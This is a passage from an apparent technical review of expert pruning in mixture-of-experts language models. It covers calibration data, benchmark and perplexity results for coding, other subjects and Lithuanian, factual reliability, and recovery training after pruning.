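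Perplexity was misleading in other cases besides the random model. Among the REAP versions of Qwen, the one with a quarter of the experts had a lower perplexity on code than the one with 37.5% (5.45 against 5.89) but scored seven points less on HumanEval+. Gemma's perplexity depended on whether the test text included the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. For the unpruned model, it was 170.8 with the template and 12.2 without. That model solves 92.7% of HumanEval+, so the higher figure doesn't reflect an inability to write code.

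Checking a few outputs is also an unreliable way to judge a pruned model's coding ability. Jha gave each pruned model eight fixed prompts and counted how many answers were empty or repetitive. One pruned version of Gemma passed on all eight prompts but solved only 9.1% of the problems in HumanEval+.

### Can better selection rescue a deep cut?

When a model keeps only a quarter of its experts, the loss might come from keeping the wrong ones. Jha tried several ways to improve on REAP's score of 78.7% on HumanEval+ for Qwen at this level. Calibrating on Qwen's own answers raised the score to 81.7%, and reserving places for the experts that general text uses most raised it to 82.9%. Both gains are within the test's margin of error, and both scores are at least six points below the original model's.

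Jha also tried to measure each expert's importance directly, by switching experts off and recording how the loss changed. Each of 2,000 trials divided the experts into two random halves and ran the same text twice, with a different half switched off each time. The results were almost pure noise. When the data was split into two independent halves, the two resulting lists of a layer's 64 most important experts had an average of 16.7 experts in common, compared with 16 expected by chance. Individual experts may still matter, but their effects are hard to detect in a model already badly broken by the loss of a random half of its experts.

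In the most informative test, Jha checked whether the pruned model fails a problem because pruning removed the particular experts that the problem needs. If so, the original model should rely more on the deleted experts for problems that the pruned model fails. Jha ran the original model on its own solutions and measured the share of gate mass that went to the deleted experts. The share averaged between 49% and 60%, and was only one percentage point higher for the failed problems than for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deep pruning therefore seems to cause a general loss of capacity. If that is correct, a better ranking of the experts will not recover most of the lost capacity.

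### Reports of collapse

He, Zou and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. According to Jha, they argue in *Less is MoE* that deleting whole experts makes models collapse on tests that require them to write something, including HumanEval and MBPP. They propose keeping all the experts and trimming the internal dimensions of each one. Jha believes the disagreement comes from the set-up, because expert pruning works when the calibration text and the tests both come from one domain but fails when a general model is expected to remain good at everything after pruning.

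How much coding ability survives depends heavily on the calibration text. DeepSeek-R1, pruned to the same number of experts, solved 61% of LiveCodeBench problems with one text and none with another. But matching the text to the task is not always enough, because the pruning criterion also has to suit the model. Gemma lost 16.5 points under REAP with Jha's coding-heavy set, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost over a third of its LiveCodeBench score with some combinations of method and coding text.

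In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a general rule for scoring experts. In their framework, as Jha, Tseng and colleagues describe it, the common scores combine up to three measures: how often the router picks an expert, how large a gate value it assigns, and how large the expert's output is. Liu and Zhang's team found that no combination is best for every purpose. Pruning for one task benefits from including frequency and gate values, while pruning for general use works better with output size alone.

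The coding results fit this rule only in part. Gate mass, which combines frequency with gate values, worked best on Gemma, as the rule would predict. But on Qwen, REAP worked best, and it deliberately leaves frequency out. Pruning by frequency alone can remove nearly all coding ability. When Lasby and colleagues used it to halve Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model's Eval+ score fell from 84.1% to 0.7%.

### Do short Python problems predict work on real projects?

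Most of the evidence so far comes from problems solvable with a single function or a short program. Programmers are more likely to want help with an existing project, where the model has to read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Lasby and colleagues tested the same pruned models on both kinds of work, including some they had pruned with cruder methods than REAP, such as one that adds up the norms of an expert's outputs.

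| Model | Eval+ | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, original | 84.1 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| 25% deleted by frequency | 73.7 | 29.6 | 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2, original | 82.8 | 43.4 | 55.4 |
| 25% deleted by frequency | 48.6 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| 50% deleted by summed norms | 72.2 | 25.3 | 57.6 |

Scores on short coding problems are a poor guide to how well a pruned model can repair real projects. Kimi-K2 pruned by frequency still solved almost half of the Eval+ problems but could not repair any real projects. When pruned by summed norms instead, it lost over 40% of its LiveCodeBench score but did as well on SWE-bench Verified as it had before pruning.

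The calibration set probably explains part of the second result, because for these large models it included records of bug fixing. The nature of the work may explain more, since a contest problem allows one attempt, while a model repairing a project can run the tests, see what went wrong and try again. Jha tested a simple version of this by showing each model the failing input and expected output for every HumanEval+ or MBPP+ program it got wrong, then giving it one chance to correct the program. The Qwen model with a quarter of its experts gained 3.9 points more from the second attempt than the original did, but still finished about six points behind, at roughly 80% against 86%. Both figures overstate how well the models would do on real projects, which rarely supply the expected output.

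Tseng and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems from real projects. With half the experts deleted, HOPE beat REAP in every configuration, by up to 6.1 points. The choice of method can therefore matter a good deal on long tasks, although it hardly mattered on HumanEval for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This comparison doesn't show how close either pruned model came to the original.

Pruning can also weaken some skills that a coding assistant needs without lowering its coding scores. Lasby and colleagues tested whether the models could call software functions correctly over a conversation of several turns. Kimi-K2's score fell from 35.5% to 26.3% when REAP deleted a quarter of its experts and to 16.4% when it deleted half, even though its SWE-bench Verified score did not fall. Qwen3-Coder's score fell only from 38.0% to 37.1% when REAP deleted half of its experts.

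Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1. They removed half the experts, using programming contest problems to choose which to keep, and the pruned model retained 96% of the full model's LiveCodeBench score. On AgentBench-OS, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into an operating system, it scored 15.97%, compared with 40.51% for the full model. When they kept the same number of experts but chose them using operating-system tasks, the score was 37.92%, so most of the loss had come from the choice of experts.

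## What does the model lose outside coding?

After losing half its experts, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its LiveCodeBench score but lost 35% to 61% of its score in each of the other five subjects that Dong and colleagues tested. They used their EASY-EP method to make three versions of the model, each keeping the 128 experts per layer that ranked highest on one kind of problem: programming, competition maths or graduate-level science. The table gives the scores, with each version's own subject in bold.

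| Test | Full model | Coding version | Maths version | Science version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 63.32 | **61.11** | 46.11 | 53.59 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.08 | 38.00 | **79.17** | 64.64 |
| GPQA (science) | 70.91 | 39.90 | 46.91 | **70.12** |
| USMLE (medicine) | 92.66 | 41.79 | 46.43 | 75.88 |
| FinanceIQ (finance) | 82.10 | 53.00 | 58.20 | 57.50 |
| AgentBench-OS (operating a computer) | 40.51 | 15.97 | 3.47 | 4.17 |

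The raw GPQA score understates the loss in science. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%, and the coding version kept only a third of the full model's lead over guessing. In medicine, the coding version did worse than a model with a random half of its experts, which scored 57.66 on USMLE. Ranking experts on code seems to remove medical experts disproportionately. That could be chance, though, and in finance the coding version did better than the random model, which scored zero.

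Expert pruning can produce something close to a specialist. In Xu and colleagues' study of dense models, by contrast, Llama calibrated mostly on code kept about as much of its general ability as of its coding ability. But DeepSeek-R1's coding version is only partly specialized, since it still answers about two fifths of medical exam questions correctly.

The model pruned for science lost less in other subjects than the one pruned for coding. The science version kept 84% of the full model's maths score, 85% of its coding score and 82% of its medical score. The coding version kept 49% in maths, 56% in science and 45% in medicine. Dong and colleagues suggest that related subjects share a core of reasoning experts, which pruning preserves. That would explain why the science version kept most of its coding score, but not why the coding version lost so much in science. Perhaps worked science answers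 draw on facts, calculation and ordinary prose, while worked programming answers need fewer facts and less prose.

Pruning for coding helped most with computer use, where the maths and science versions failed almost completely. The coding version still lost most of its score there. Coding assistants do much of their work by typing commands, so many programmers would experience this as a loss of coding ability.

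### Perplexity on ordinary conversation

Jha measured the damage more crudely, with perplexity on code and on general conversation. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, pruned with REAP.

| Experts kept | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 |

Perplexity on conversation more than doubled with half the experts kept and rose sixfold with three eighths kept, even though 30% of the calibration samples were general conversation. Adding some general text to a coding set is therefore not enough to protect general ability.

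Gemma-4-26B-A4B followed the same pattern. When Jha removed half of its experts using gate mass, the best criterion for that model, perplexity rose by about half on code (12.2 to 18.5) and more than tripled on conversation (26.3 to 91.9). Removing half at random raised conversation perplexity only to 54.6, which again suggests that choosing experts for code harms other subjects more than choosing them at random does.

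Perplexity can't show which abilities the model has lost. Qwen's rise from 5.20 to 12.00 means that the average probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 2.3. The same rise could happen if every token became 2.3 times less likely, making the model slightly worse at everything, or if a tenth of the tokens became about 4,000 times less likely and the rest didn't change, because the model had lost one subject or language entirely.

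Perplexity also doesn't test whether the model's own answers are true or follow instructions, and it can improve when it should get worse. Deleting a quarter of Gemma's experts with REAP improved its perplexity on conversation from 26.3 to 18.5, but is unlikely to have made the model better at conversation. Jha calls perplexity a coarse proxy for what is lost and doesn't claim that the pruned models are safe general assistants.

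### Fluent text with wrong facts

In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruned models write fluent text that gets facts wrong, which is harder to catch than gibberish. They pruned four MoE models for biomedicine rather than coding, using 128 biomedical instructions to calibrate the pruning. The pruned models then summarized medical research and news articles, and three other language models judged whether each summary was faithful to its source.

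On medical text, two of the four models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stayed about as reliable with half of their experts deleted, provided that a good method chose which ones to delete. On news, which was outside the calibration domain, unfaithful summaries became more common much earlier in pruning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with only 32 experts per layer, the share of unfaithful summaries rose from 1.3% to 11.1% with 37.5% of the experts deleted. In Qwen3.6, the increase came later, but the share had risen from 2.7% to 12.2% by the time 62.5% of the experts were deleted.

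The usual automatic scores for summaries measure how closely the wording or meaning matches a reference summary. They changed by less than 2% over the same range, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

With three quarters of its experts deleted, Qwen3.6 wrote summaries of research papers that averaged 97 words, down from 205. In side-by-side comparisons with the original model, the judges found unsupported claims in fewer of the pruned model's summaries than they had at half pruning. This improvement is misleading because shorter summaries make fewer claims. When the judges rated each summary on its own, they found 17.9% unfaithful, up from 11.9%.

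The language models used as judges are only partly reliable. Three people checked 30 of the summaries. They mostly agreed with the judges about heavily pruned models, but on the eight summaries from lightly pruned models the agreement was no better than chance. A model that had lost a quarter of its experts wrote "mg/ml" where the source had "ng/ml", a millionfold error, and two of the three judges missed it. Small differences between lightly pruned models therefore mean little in this study, but the large increases on news are probably real.

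The news result is most comparable to asking a coding model for prose about anything other than code, but the comparison is loose because a different calibration set would keep different experts.

### Languages other than English

Coding calibration sets consist largely of code and English, so a model pruned with them is likely to get worse at other human languages. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) measured this loss without using code. The study used REAP to prune four models, including the two that Jha studied. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or an equal mixture, and came from either Wikipedia or European Parliament proceedings.

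When a quarter of the experts were deleted using English calibration data, the models lost a median of 1.7 points on an English reading test and 21.4 points on the same test in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, below the 25% expected from guessing.

At this level of pruning, 90% to 94% of the experts kept were the same whether calibration used English or Lithuanian, so the damage came from a small number of differences. In the last layers of the original models, 55% to 72% of expert selections for Lithuanian text go to eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Pruning with English calibration deleted between one and three of those eight per layer, depending on the model. REAP scores an expert only on the calibration tokens that reach it, so an expert that matters for Lithuanian may score low because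 it contributes little when processing English.

Rasymas and Kvedaras point out that this explanation rests on correlations and doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed in Lithuanian even though it lost little additional Lithuanian routing.

The pruned models both read and wrote Lithuanian badly. In the translations they finished, about a third of the words looked Lithuanian but appeared in neither the reference translations nor the original models' output. Some of these may be rare but correct forms, but many are invented. When half of the experts were removed, 59% of the translations into Lithuanian contained more English than Lithuanian.

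Lithuanian calibration did not damage English in the same way. English reading scores averaged 2.5 points higher than with English calibration, and only the prediction of English text got slightly worse. This may be because the model spreads English processing over many experts, most of which it also uses for Lithuanian.

Other evidence suggests that the calibration language hardly matters under moderate pruning. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned GPT-OSS-20B using English web text for calibration and tested it on exam questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. English calibration worked well in all seven languages and fell behind only when they removed a large share of the experts.

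The studies might disagree because they tested different languages. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of the pages in a recent web crawl, compared with 42.6% for English, and the languages in the GPT-OSS test are all much better represented than Lithuanian. The type of test doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies used multiple-choice questions. But they also used different models and different ways of choosing experts, so the cause isn't certain.

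The loss also depends on the task. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested two pruned models on five tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. One task was to write a short advertisement for a domain name in a requested language. At least 68% of the calibration text was English. When REAP deleted a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, the share of non-English advertisements that were acceptable fell from 92.6% to 76.6%, while the share for English stayed above 98%. A common fault was copying the first words of the English instructions before continuing in the requested language, as in "This dominio es...".

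On the other four tasks, which included sorting products and extracting brand names, results in other languages were about as good as in English, with a significant gap in only one of 32 comparisons. The advertisement test slightly favors English, because starting in English counts as a failure only for the other languages. The result still suggests that a pruned model may understand a request in Spanish but struggle to write the reply.

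### Calibrating on a mixture

If the calibration set determines which abilities survive pruning, a developer can protect abilities other than coding by adding examples of them to the set. Dong and colleagues did this by averaging DeepSeek-R1's expert scores across all their subjects, again keeping 128 experts per layer.

| Test | Full model | Coding only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 63.32 | 61.11 | 57.63 |
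| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.08 | 38.00 | 75.94 |
| GPQA (science) | 70.91 | 39.90 | 70.36 |
| USMLE (medicine) | 92.66 | 41.79 | 91.20 |
| FinanceIQ (finance) | 82.10 | 53.00 | 57.95 |
| AgentBench-OS (operating a computer) | 40.51 | 15.97 | 34.17 |

The mixture restored nearly all of the model's performance in maths, science and medicine and most of its performance in computer use, but lowered its coding score by 3.5 points. The result is a smaller general model rather than a specialist, which is a good trade-off for most programmers.

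Finance is an exception. The mixture included it, and a version of the model pruned only for finance scored 78.80, yet the mixed version scored barely more than the coding version. On DeepSeek-V3-0324, the same recipe raised the finance score from 64.22 to 72.26. Deleting experts can't add financial knowledge, so the score probably depends partly on whether the model answers in the expected format. The mixture also reduced coding performance more on DeepSeek-V3, which scored 40.72 instead of 46.71.

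The mixture worked only with a good way of scoring experts. When Dong and colleagues scored experts by gate mass on the same mixture, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 31.67 across their eight tests, compared with 61.47 with EASY-EP and 67.20 for the full model.

Mixing general data into the calibration set also lowers domain performance more when fewer experts remain. Yamaguchi and colleagues added general instructions to their biomedical calibration set and pruned Qwen3.6 with EASY-EP. With half the experts left, the added instructions raised the average score on four general tests from 0.689 to 0.915 and barely changed the score on biomedical writing tasks (0.554 to 0.548).

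With a quarter of the experts left (64 per layer), including general instructions raised the general score from 0.387 to 0.597 but lowered the score on medical exams from 0.665 to 0.563. The share of unfaithful summaries doubled for research papers, from 17.9% to 35.8%, and rose for news from 21.1% to 32.3%, although the general instructions might have been expected to protect news summaries. With so few experts, each one kept for general use displaces one that the specialty needs, and the model may end up unreliable at both.

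An equal mixture of Lithuanian and English did almost as well as Lithuanian alone: it was 3 points worse on Lithuanian reading and 1 point worse on a 100-point translation score.

### Keeping one expert of each kind

Even with a mixed calibration set, pruning experts by rank can keep several similar ones and delete the only one that is good at something rarer. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to prevent this.

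1. Choose a core of general experts, the set that best reproduces the layer's original output.
2. Run a mixed calibration set through the model, and sort its tokens into groups according to the numbers that enter the layer. The groups serve as rough subjects, without anyone having to label them. Make as many groups as there are places left to fill.
3. Run each remaining expert alone on every group, and record how far its output is from the full layer's.
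4. Put experts in the same cluster if they are good and bad at the same subjects. Make one cluster per place.
5. From each cluster, keep the expert whose activity is most concentrated on particular tokens.

Suppose that three places are left for four experts, and that these are their errors.

| Expert | Code | Maths | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| R | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| S | 5 | 1 | 6 |

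P and Q are both best at code, second-best at maths and worst at news, so the method puts them in one cluster and keeps only one of them. R and S each form their own cluster, so it keeps both. A method that ranked them by code would have put R last and deleted it.

Hu and colleagues cut Mixtral-8x7B from eight experts per layer to four. When they used web text to choose the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's output, the model solved 1.22% of HumanEval problems, compared with 71.34% when they used Mosaic Pruning.

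The Mosaic Pruning results call for caution. With six experts left, the Mosaic model scored 83.54% on HumanEval but only 15.95% on MBPP. Both tests consist of short Python tasks, so a model that does well on the first should score far better than 15.95% on the second. At least one of the scores probably reflects a fault in the test set-up. On an early Qwen model with 60 experts per layer, Mosaic Pruning did little to preserve coding ability, and the model solved 14% of HumanEval with 50 experts and 3% with 40. Both models are old and unlike the ones people now want to prune for coding.

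Hu and colleagues tested the effect of calibration text alone by replacing web text with their mixture while still choosing experts the old way. Mixtral's average on seven general tests barely changed, from 72.73 to 72.79, and the Qwen model's fell from 55.11 to 49.47. Dong and colleagues' mixture, by contrast, restored nearly all of the lost performance. One difference is that Dong and colleagues gave every subject equal weight, while the older method minimizes the total error over all the text, so longer texts count for more.

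### Is broad web text enough?

Web text, which contains a little of everything, worked as a ready-made calibration mixture in one study and failed in another. Salim and colleagues pruned GPT-OSS-20B using either web text or competition maths problems, then tested it on maths questions and a broad exam. The model calibrated on maths scored slightly higher on the maths (40.8% against 38.9%), and the one calibrated on web text scored higher on the exam (61.7% against 58.5%). But when Dong and colleagues halved DeepSeek-R1 using web text, the model solved no competition maths or programming problems, and its science score fell to 28.92, close to guessing.

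The conflict is at least partly due to differences between the tests. The GPT-OSS comparison used multiple-choice questions, while the DeepSeek-R1 tests required long written reasoning, which web text seldom contains. Salim and colleagues also describe their comparison as preliminary. Every pruned version in it beat the original model, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%. This suggests their set-up understated what the original could do.

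The same model did much worse on harder tests. When Yamaguchi and colleagues calibrated GPT-OSS-20B on biomedical data and deleted only an eighth of its experts, it lost 32.4% of its score on general tests, which included writing programs and following detailed instructions. They didn't use web text for that calibration, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to accept that GPT-OSS-20B is robust to pruning in general. For a model that has to write code, the evidence is firmly against calibrating on web text alone.

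### Which losses would a programmer notice?

Someone who asks in English for short, well-specified functions would probably notice very little. The model is likely to fail first at typing commands or calling tools. When Lasby and colleagues deleted half of Kimi-K2's experts, its function-calling score fell by more than half, even though the model repaired as many software projects as before.

A pruned model may also produce more broken output. One of the Hostinger tasks in Rasymas and Kvedaras' study was close to programming, since the model had to write a complete marketing email in HTML and return it inside a JSON structure. Qwen3-30B-A3B did this as well as before with a quarter of its experts deleted, but with half deleted its score fell from 70.2 to 45.3. Over 90% of that loss came from outright failures, such as unreadable JSON or missing HTML. The share of answers with layouts too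 wide for a phone screen rose from 10% to 35%, and the number that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. The emails that passed the basic checks were nearly as good as the original model's. The damage occurred even though the calibration set included this task.

Lost knowledge would matter to programmers who rely on the model for knowledge of the field their software serves. A model that has lost much of its medical knowledge can still write a correct loop over patient records, but it is less likely to flag a dose in the wrong unit. A programmer working in Lithuanian would have trouble much sooner than one working in English, and might be able to use the code but not the comments.

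Most of these failures are easy to see because the command fails, the page breaks or the comment is in the wrong language. Factual errors in fluent prose are harder to catch. If a pruned model writes documentation that misdescribes a library's behaviour, no test will fail, and the programmer may only find out when somebody relies on the documentation.

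## Can further training restore what pruning removed?

Recovery training can restore part of what pruning removed, and sometimes most of it. In a common version, the original model answers a set of prompts, often the calibration prompts, and the pruned model trains on those answers, so nobody has to write new training data. The deleted parts stay deleted, so any recovered ability has to come from the remaining weights.

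### Why training helps when the experts are gone

Some of the damage comes from routing. When the router can no longer pick a deleted expert, it picks a lower-ranked one instead, and the original training probably did little to make that expert a good substitute.

In *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, Hyeon and Do (2026) call this problem a router–expert mismatch. They ran 100 general questions through Qwen3-30B-A3B and compressed versions of it. The compressed models' choice of experts differed more from the original's in deeper layers, because each layer works on the altered output of the one before.

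Their remedy trains only the router. At each position in a text, the original model gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the pruned model gives it q(v). Training adjusts the router to reduce

Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the original gives "return" a probability of 0.9 and "print" 0.1, while the pruned model gives each 0.5. The sum is 0.37. If training moves the pruned model to 0.8 and 0.2, the sum falls to 0.04.

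Hyeon and Do report that retraining the router consistently improves compressed models, and that it helps Qwen3-30B-A3B much more than Mixtral-8x7B. When half the experts are removed from each model, Qwen's router can still choose among more than four billion sets of eight experts, while Mixtral's has only six pairs, so Mixtral has less to gain from better routing.

Training can also shift some of the deleted experts' work onto the attention modules and any shared expert.

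### Retraining a coding model with a quarter of its experts

Jha relied on both effects when he retrained the version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pruned to a quarter of its experts. He had the original model answer all 2,047 calibration prompts, then trained the pruned model on the 1,863 exchanges that were short enough.

Jha used LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to add to it. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million weights, while a correction of the size Jha used has about 262,000. His software could not attach corrections to the surviving experts because of the way Qwen stores them, so those experts stayed frozen. He applied LoRA to the attention modules and the shared expert, and trained the router in full. This involved under 1% of the model's parameters and took less than three hours on one machine.

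| Measure | Original | Pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (% solved) | 89.0 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| MBPP+ (% solved) | 77.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Perplexity on code | 5.38 | 5.45 | 4.85 |
| Perplexity on conversation | 5.20 | 30.9 | 9.4 |

The coding scores don't support Jha's conclusion that training restored most of the lost capability. Pruning reduced the number of problems the model solved across the two benchmarks by 60, and training raised it by 19. That gain is probably real. The retrained model solved 43 problems that the pruned model had failed and failed 24 that the pruned model had solved, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. Only one of the 43 shares a long run of words with the training set.

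Reserving places for the experts used most on general text, without any retraining, left the pruned model only two problems short of the retrained one on HumanEval+. Jha reports no run that combines reserved places with retraining.

The retrained model's perplexity on code fell below the original model's because it had just trained on the same kind of text as the test set, so it isn't a better coder than the original. Perplexity on conversation fell much more, but about 30% of the training prompts were general conversation, so the drop doesn't show that training on code alone restores general ability. It also doesn't show that the model regained any particular knowledge, such as medicine, since a model can relearn the usual phrasing of a chat answer without relearning the facts.

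Jha also found that recovery results are easy to get wrong. Twice he evaluated what he thought was the retrained model and got almost exactly the pruned model's scores. In one case a later step had pruned the saved model again, and in the other, rounding had erased the small changes from training. He now compares the files byte by byte before trusting a result.

### Is light training enough?

Jha contrasts his result with a study of translation, *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026). Martin and colleagues state that training a small set of parameters, as LoRA does, is not enough to recover whole deleted blocks. They report no experiment that tests this claim; all of their recovery runs trained every remaining weight.

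One study pruned GPT-OSS-20B by ranking experts on gate mass during translation and keeping more experts in the layers where routing differs most between languages. It measured translation quality with xCOMET, which runs from 0 to 1. Deleting half of the experts lowered the average score only from 0.942 to 0.930 without further training, and deleting 69% lowered it to 0.859.

Training on 10,000 translations written by the original model raised the second score to 0.904, and a model with 75% of its experts deleted reached 0.902. A model with 28 of the 32 experts in each layer deleted failed on every input before training and scored 0.871 afterwards. The model with 75% deleted is still 0.04 below the baseline, so the abstract's claim that it recovers baseline performance is too generous.

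Most of the remaining loss was in translation out of English, even though the training data contained only that direction. Translation into English recovered almost completely, to 0.930 from an original 0.958, even with 28 experts per layer removed. Ten thousand examples in one direction can't have taught the model the other direction from nothing, so the ability must have survived the pruning in a form the model couldn't use. Martin and colleagues make a similar argument, because the heavily pruned models failed mostly by looping or never giving a final answer, and the translations they did finish were often good.

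With 75% of the experts deleted, training on the model's own translations and training on human ones gave the same average score, 0.902, across the five languages that appear in both sets of results. With 88% deleted, the model's own translations gave 0.871 and the human ones 0.833. The comparison is rough because the runs with human translations trained a separate model for each language.

Jha suggests that light training may recover coding ability more easily than translation ability. The two studies can't establish this, because they used different models and only one tried light training. The number of remaining experts is a better reason to expect LoRA to work poorly on the most extreme translation model. GPT-OSS-20B uses four experts per token, and that model had only four left in each layer, so every token used all of them. The router in Jha's model could still select from 64 experts.

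The same team again trained every weight for its translation competition entry, *ESTS at WMT26* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026), and again did not compare this with lighter training. One model, with 63% of its parameters removed, scored 0.271 at translating into Egyptian Arabic, compared with 0.258 for the unpruned GPT-OSS-20B. Training can evidently add ability as well as restore it. However, the pruned model's score may be inflated, because GPT-5.1 wrote both the translations used to train it and the reference translations used for scoring.

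*PERP* (2023) reports that retraining as little as 0.05% of the parameters repairs much of the damage from removing scattered weights. But that kind of pruning is less drastic than expert pruning, because it leaves part of every matrix in place instead of removing whole matrices.

### What comes back after removing whole layers

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tracked several abilities through pruning and recovery that targeted no particular domain. They scored each layer of four dense models, of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, with the formula that EASY-EP uses to weight tokens, 1 − cos(h, h′). They then removed the lowest-scoring layers, which change the direction of the vectors passing through them least. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B each lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B four of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B seven of 28. The models can't be ranked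 by how well they withstood pruning, because the researchers chose each cut to cause damage without reducing every score to its lowest level.

To create training data for recovery, the researchers had each unpruned model answer six kinds of prompts: JSON output, function calls, detailed instructions, maths, harmful requests and general questions. They discarded answers that failed an automatic check, such as maths answers with the wrong final number. They then trained each pruned model on equal amounts of the remaining data from all six kinds, using LoRA on every layer.

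The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its original score after pruning, after 1 million tokens of training and after 4.48 million. The researchers also tested refusals.

| Ability | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 → 88 → 90 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 4 → 97 → 98 |
| Maths | 7 → 38 → 58 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 2 → 21 → 37 |
| JSON output | 6 → 149 → 133 | 4 → 73 → 75 | 21 → 90 → 95 | 49 → 77 → 86 |
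| Following instructions | 43 → 67 → 70 | 20 → 58 → 59 | 33 → 70 → 77 | 66 → 71 → 73 |
| Knowledge | 76 → 115 → 115 | 57 → 67 → 67 | 87 → 96 → 94 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

Pruning cut function calling and maths to between 0% and 7% of their original scores in every model. Function calling then recovered quickly in three of the four models, but maths was still below 60% in all four after the longer training. None of the tests involved writing a program, but these two skills are relevant to coding because a coding assistant needs to call functions and, in both maths and coding, one wrong step can spoil the answer.

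Function calling probably recovered faster than maths because much of the loss was in the format. After pruning, Llama wrote a readable function call for only 6% of prompts and Qwen for none. A model can relearn a format from a few hundred examples. Maths needs several correct steps in a row, so a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a five-step problem only 33% of the time, and even 95% accuracy per step gives only 77%.

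The scores above 100% reflect new learning rather than recovery, because the original Llama produced valid JSON for only 32% of the prompts. The knowledge exam scores make the pruned models look better than they are, because guessing alone gets 25%. Llama's score, 76% of the original's, is no better than chance. The training data also resembled the tests (the maths prompts came from the training half of the same benchmark), so recovery on other tasks would probably be weaker.

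Problems with format explain only some of the errors that pruned models make. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and neurons from Llama models in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. With half removed, 27% of answers to school-level maths problems were endless repetition or otherwise incoherent, up from 0.3%. They argue that recovery mostly has to repair the form of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. But incoherent answers made up only about 30% of the failures, so most of the wrong answers were coherent.

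Dhoka and colleagues also compared applying LoRA to all layers with fully training only the last three. The two methods did about equally well on Llama, but on the other three models, training the last three layers kept 5 to 18 percentage points less of the original scores on average. In these small models, adjusting every layer slightly usually worked better than fully training a few.

### Why longer training beat a planned mixture

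Since maths recovers so slowly, it seems sensible to give it more of the training data. Dhoka and colleagues tested a planner that works out the mixture from trial runs. It trained 21 trial models on up to 300,000 tokens each, 3.48 million in total, and fitted the recovery of each ability to the curve

r(x) = r₀ + a · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here r₀ is the share of the original score left after pruning, x is the amount of relevant training, a is the most that training can add, and τ is the amount of training needed to get 63% of that gain. The planner then divided 1 million tokens among the six kinds of data to maximize the predicted total.

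With an equal split of 1 million tokens, maths reached 38% of its original score on Llama and 21% on OLMo. The better of two versions of the planner raised these figures to 55% and 35%, but only the OLMo gain held up when the researchers allowed for random variation between training runs. On Llama, the planner also switched to training the last three layers, and that change alone brought maths to 49% in a single run with an equal split. On Qwen and SmolLM2, the planner gave maths 4% to 12% of the tokens, and maths did slightly worse than with the equal split.

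This comparison leaves out the tokens used to train the trial models. Those made up 78% of the planner's training tokens, and they improved only the plan, because the final model doesn't start from the trial models. When the equal split received the same total of 4.48 million tokens, its maths scores were at least as high as those of any plan: 58% against 55% on Llama, 29% against 19% on Qwen, 34% against 10% on SmolLM2, and 37% against 35% on OLMo. Only the SmolLM2 difference passed the stricter statistical test. Averaged over all the abilities, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

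The planner failed because a short trial can't distinguish an ability that recovers slowly from one that can't recover. On SmolLM2, the fitted curve implied that training could add only 4 percentage points to maths, but the longer run added 28. On Llama, the planner predicted full recovery at 4.48 million tokens, but the actual result was 58%. The longer equal split avoided the problem by giving maths about 750,000 tokens regardless of the trial results, at least six times what the planner gave it on Qwen and SmolLM2.

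Longer training also had a drawback, since SmolLM2's function calling fell from 93% to 77%. Planning might still be worthwhile if a developer could reuse one plan for many models, but giving maths a large share, with no trials, might work just as well. Dhoka and colleagues tested neither idea.

### Does it matter which parts were pruned?

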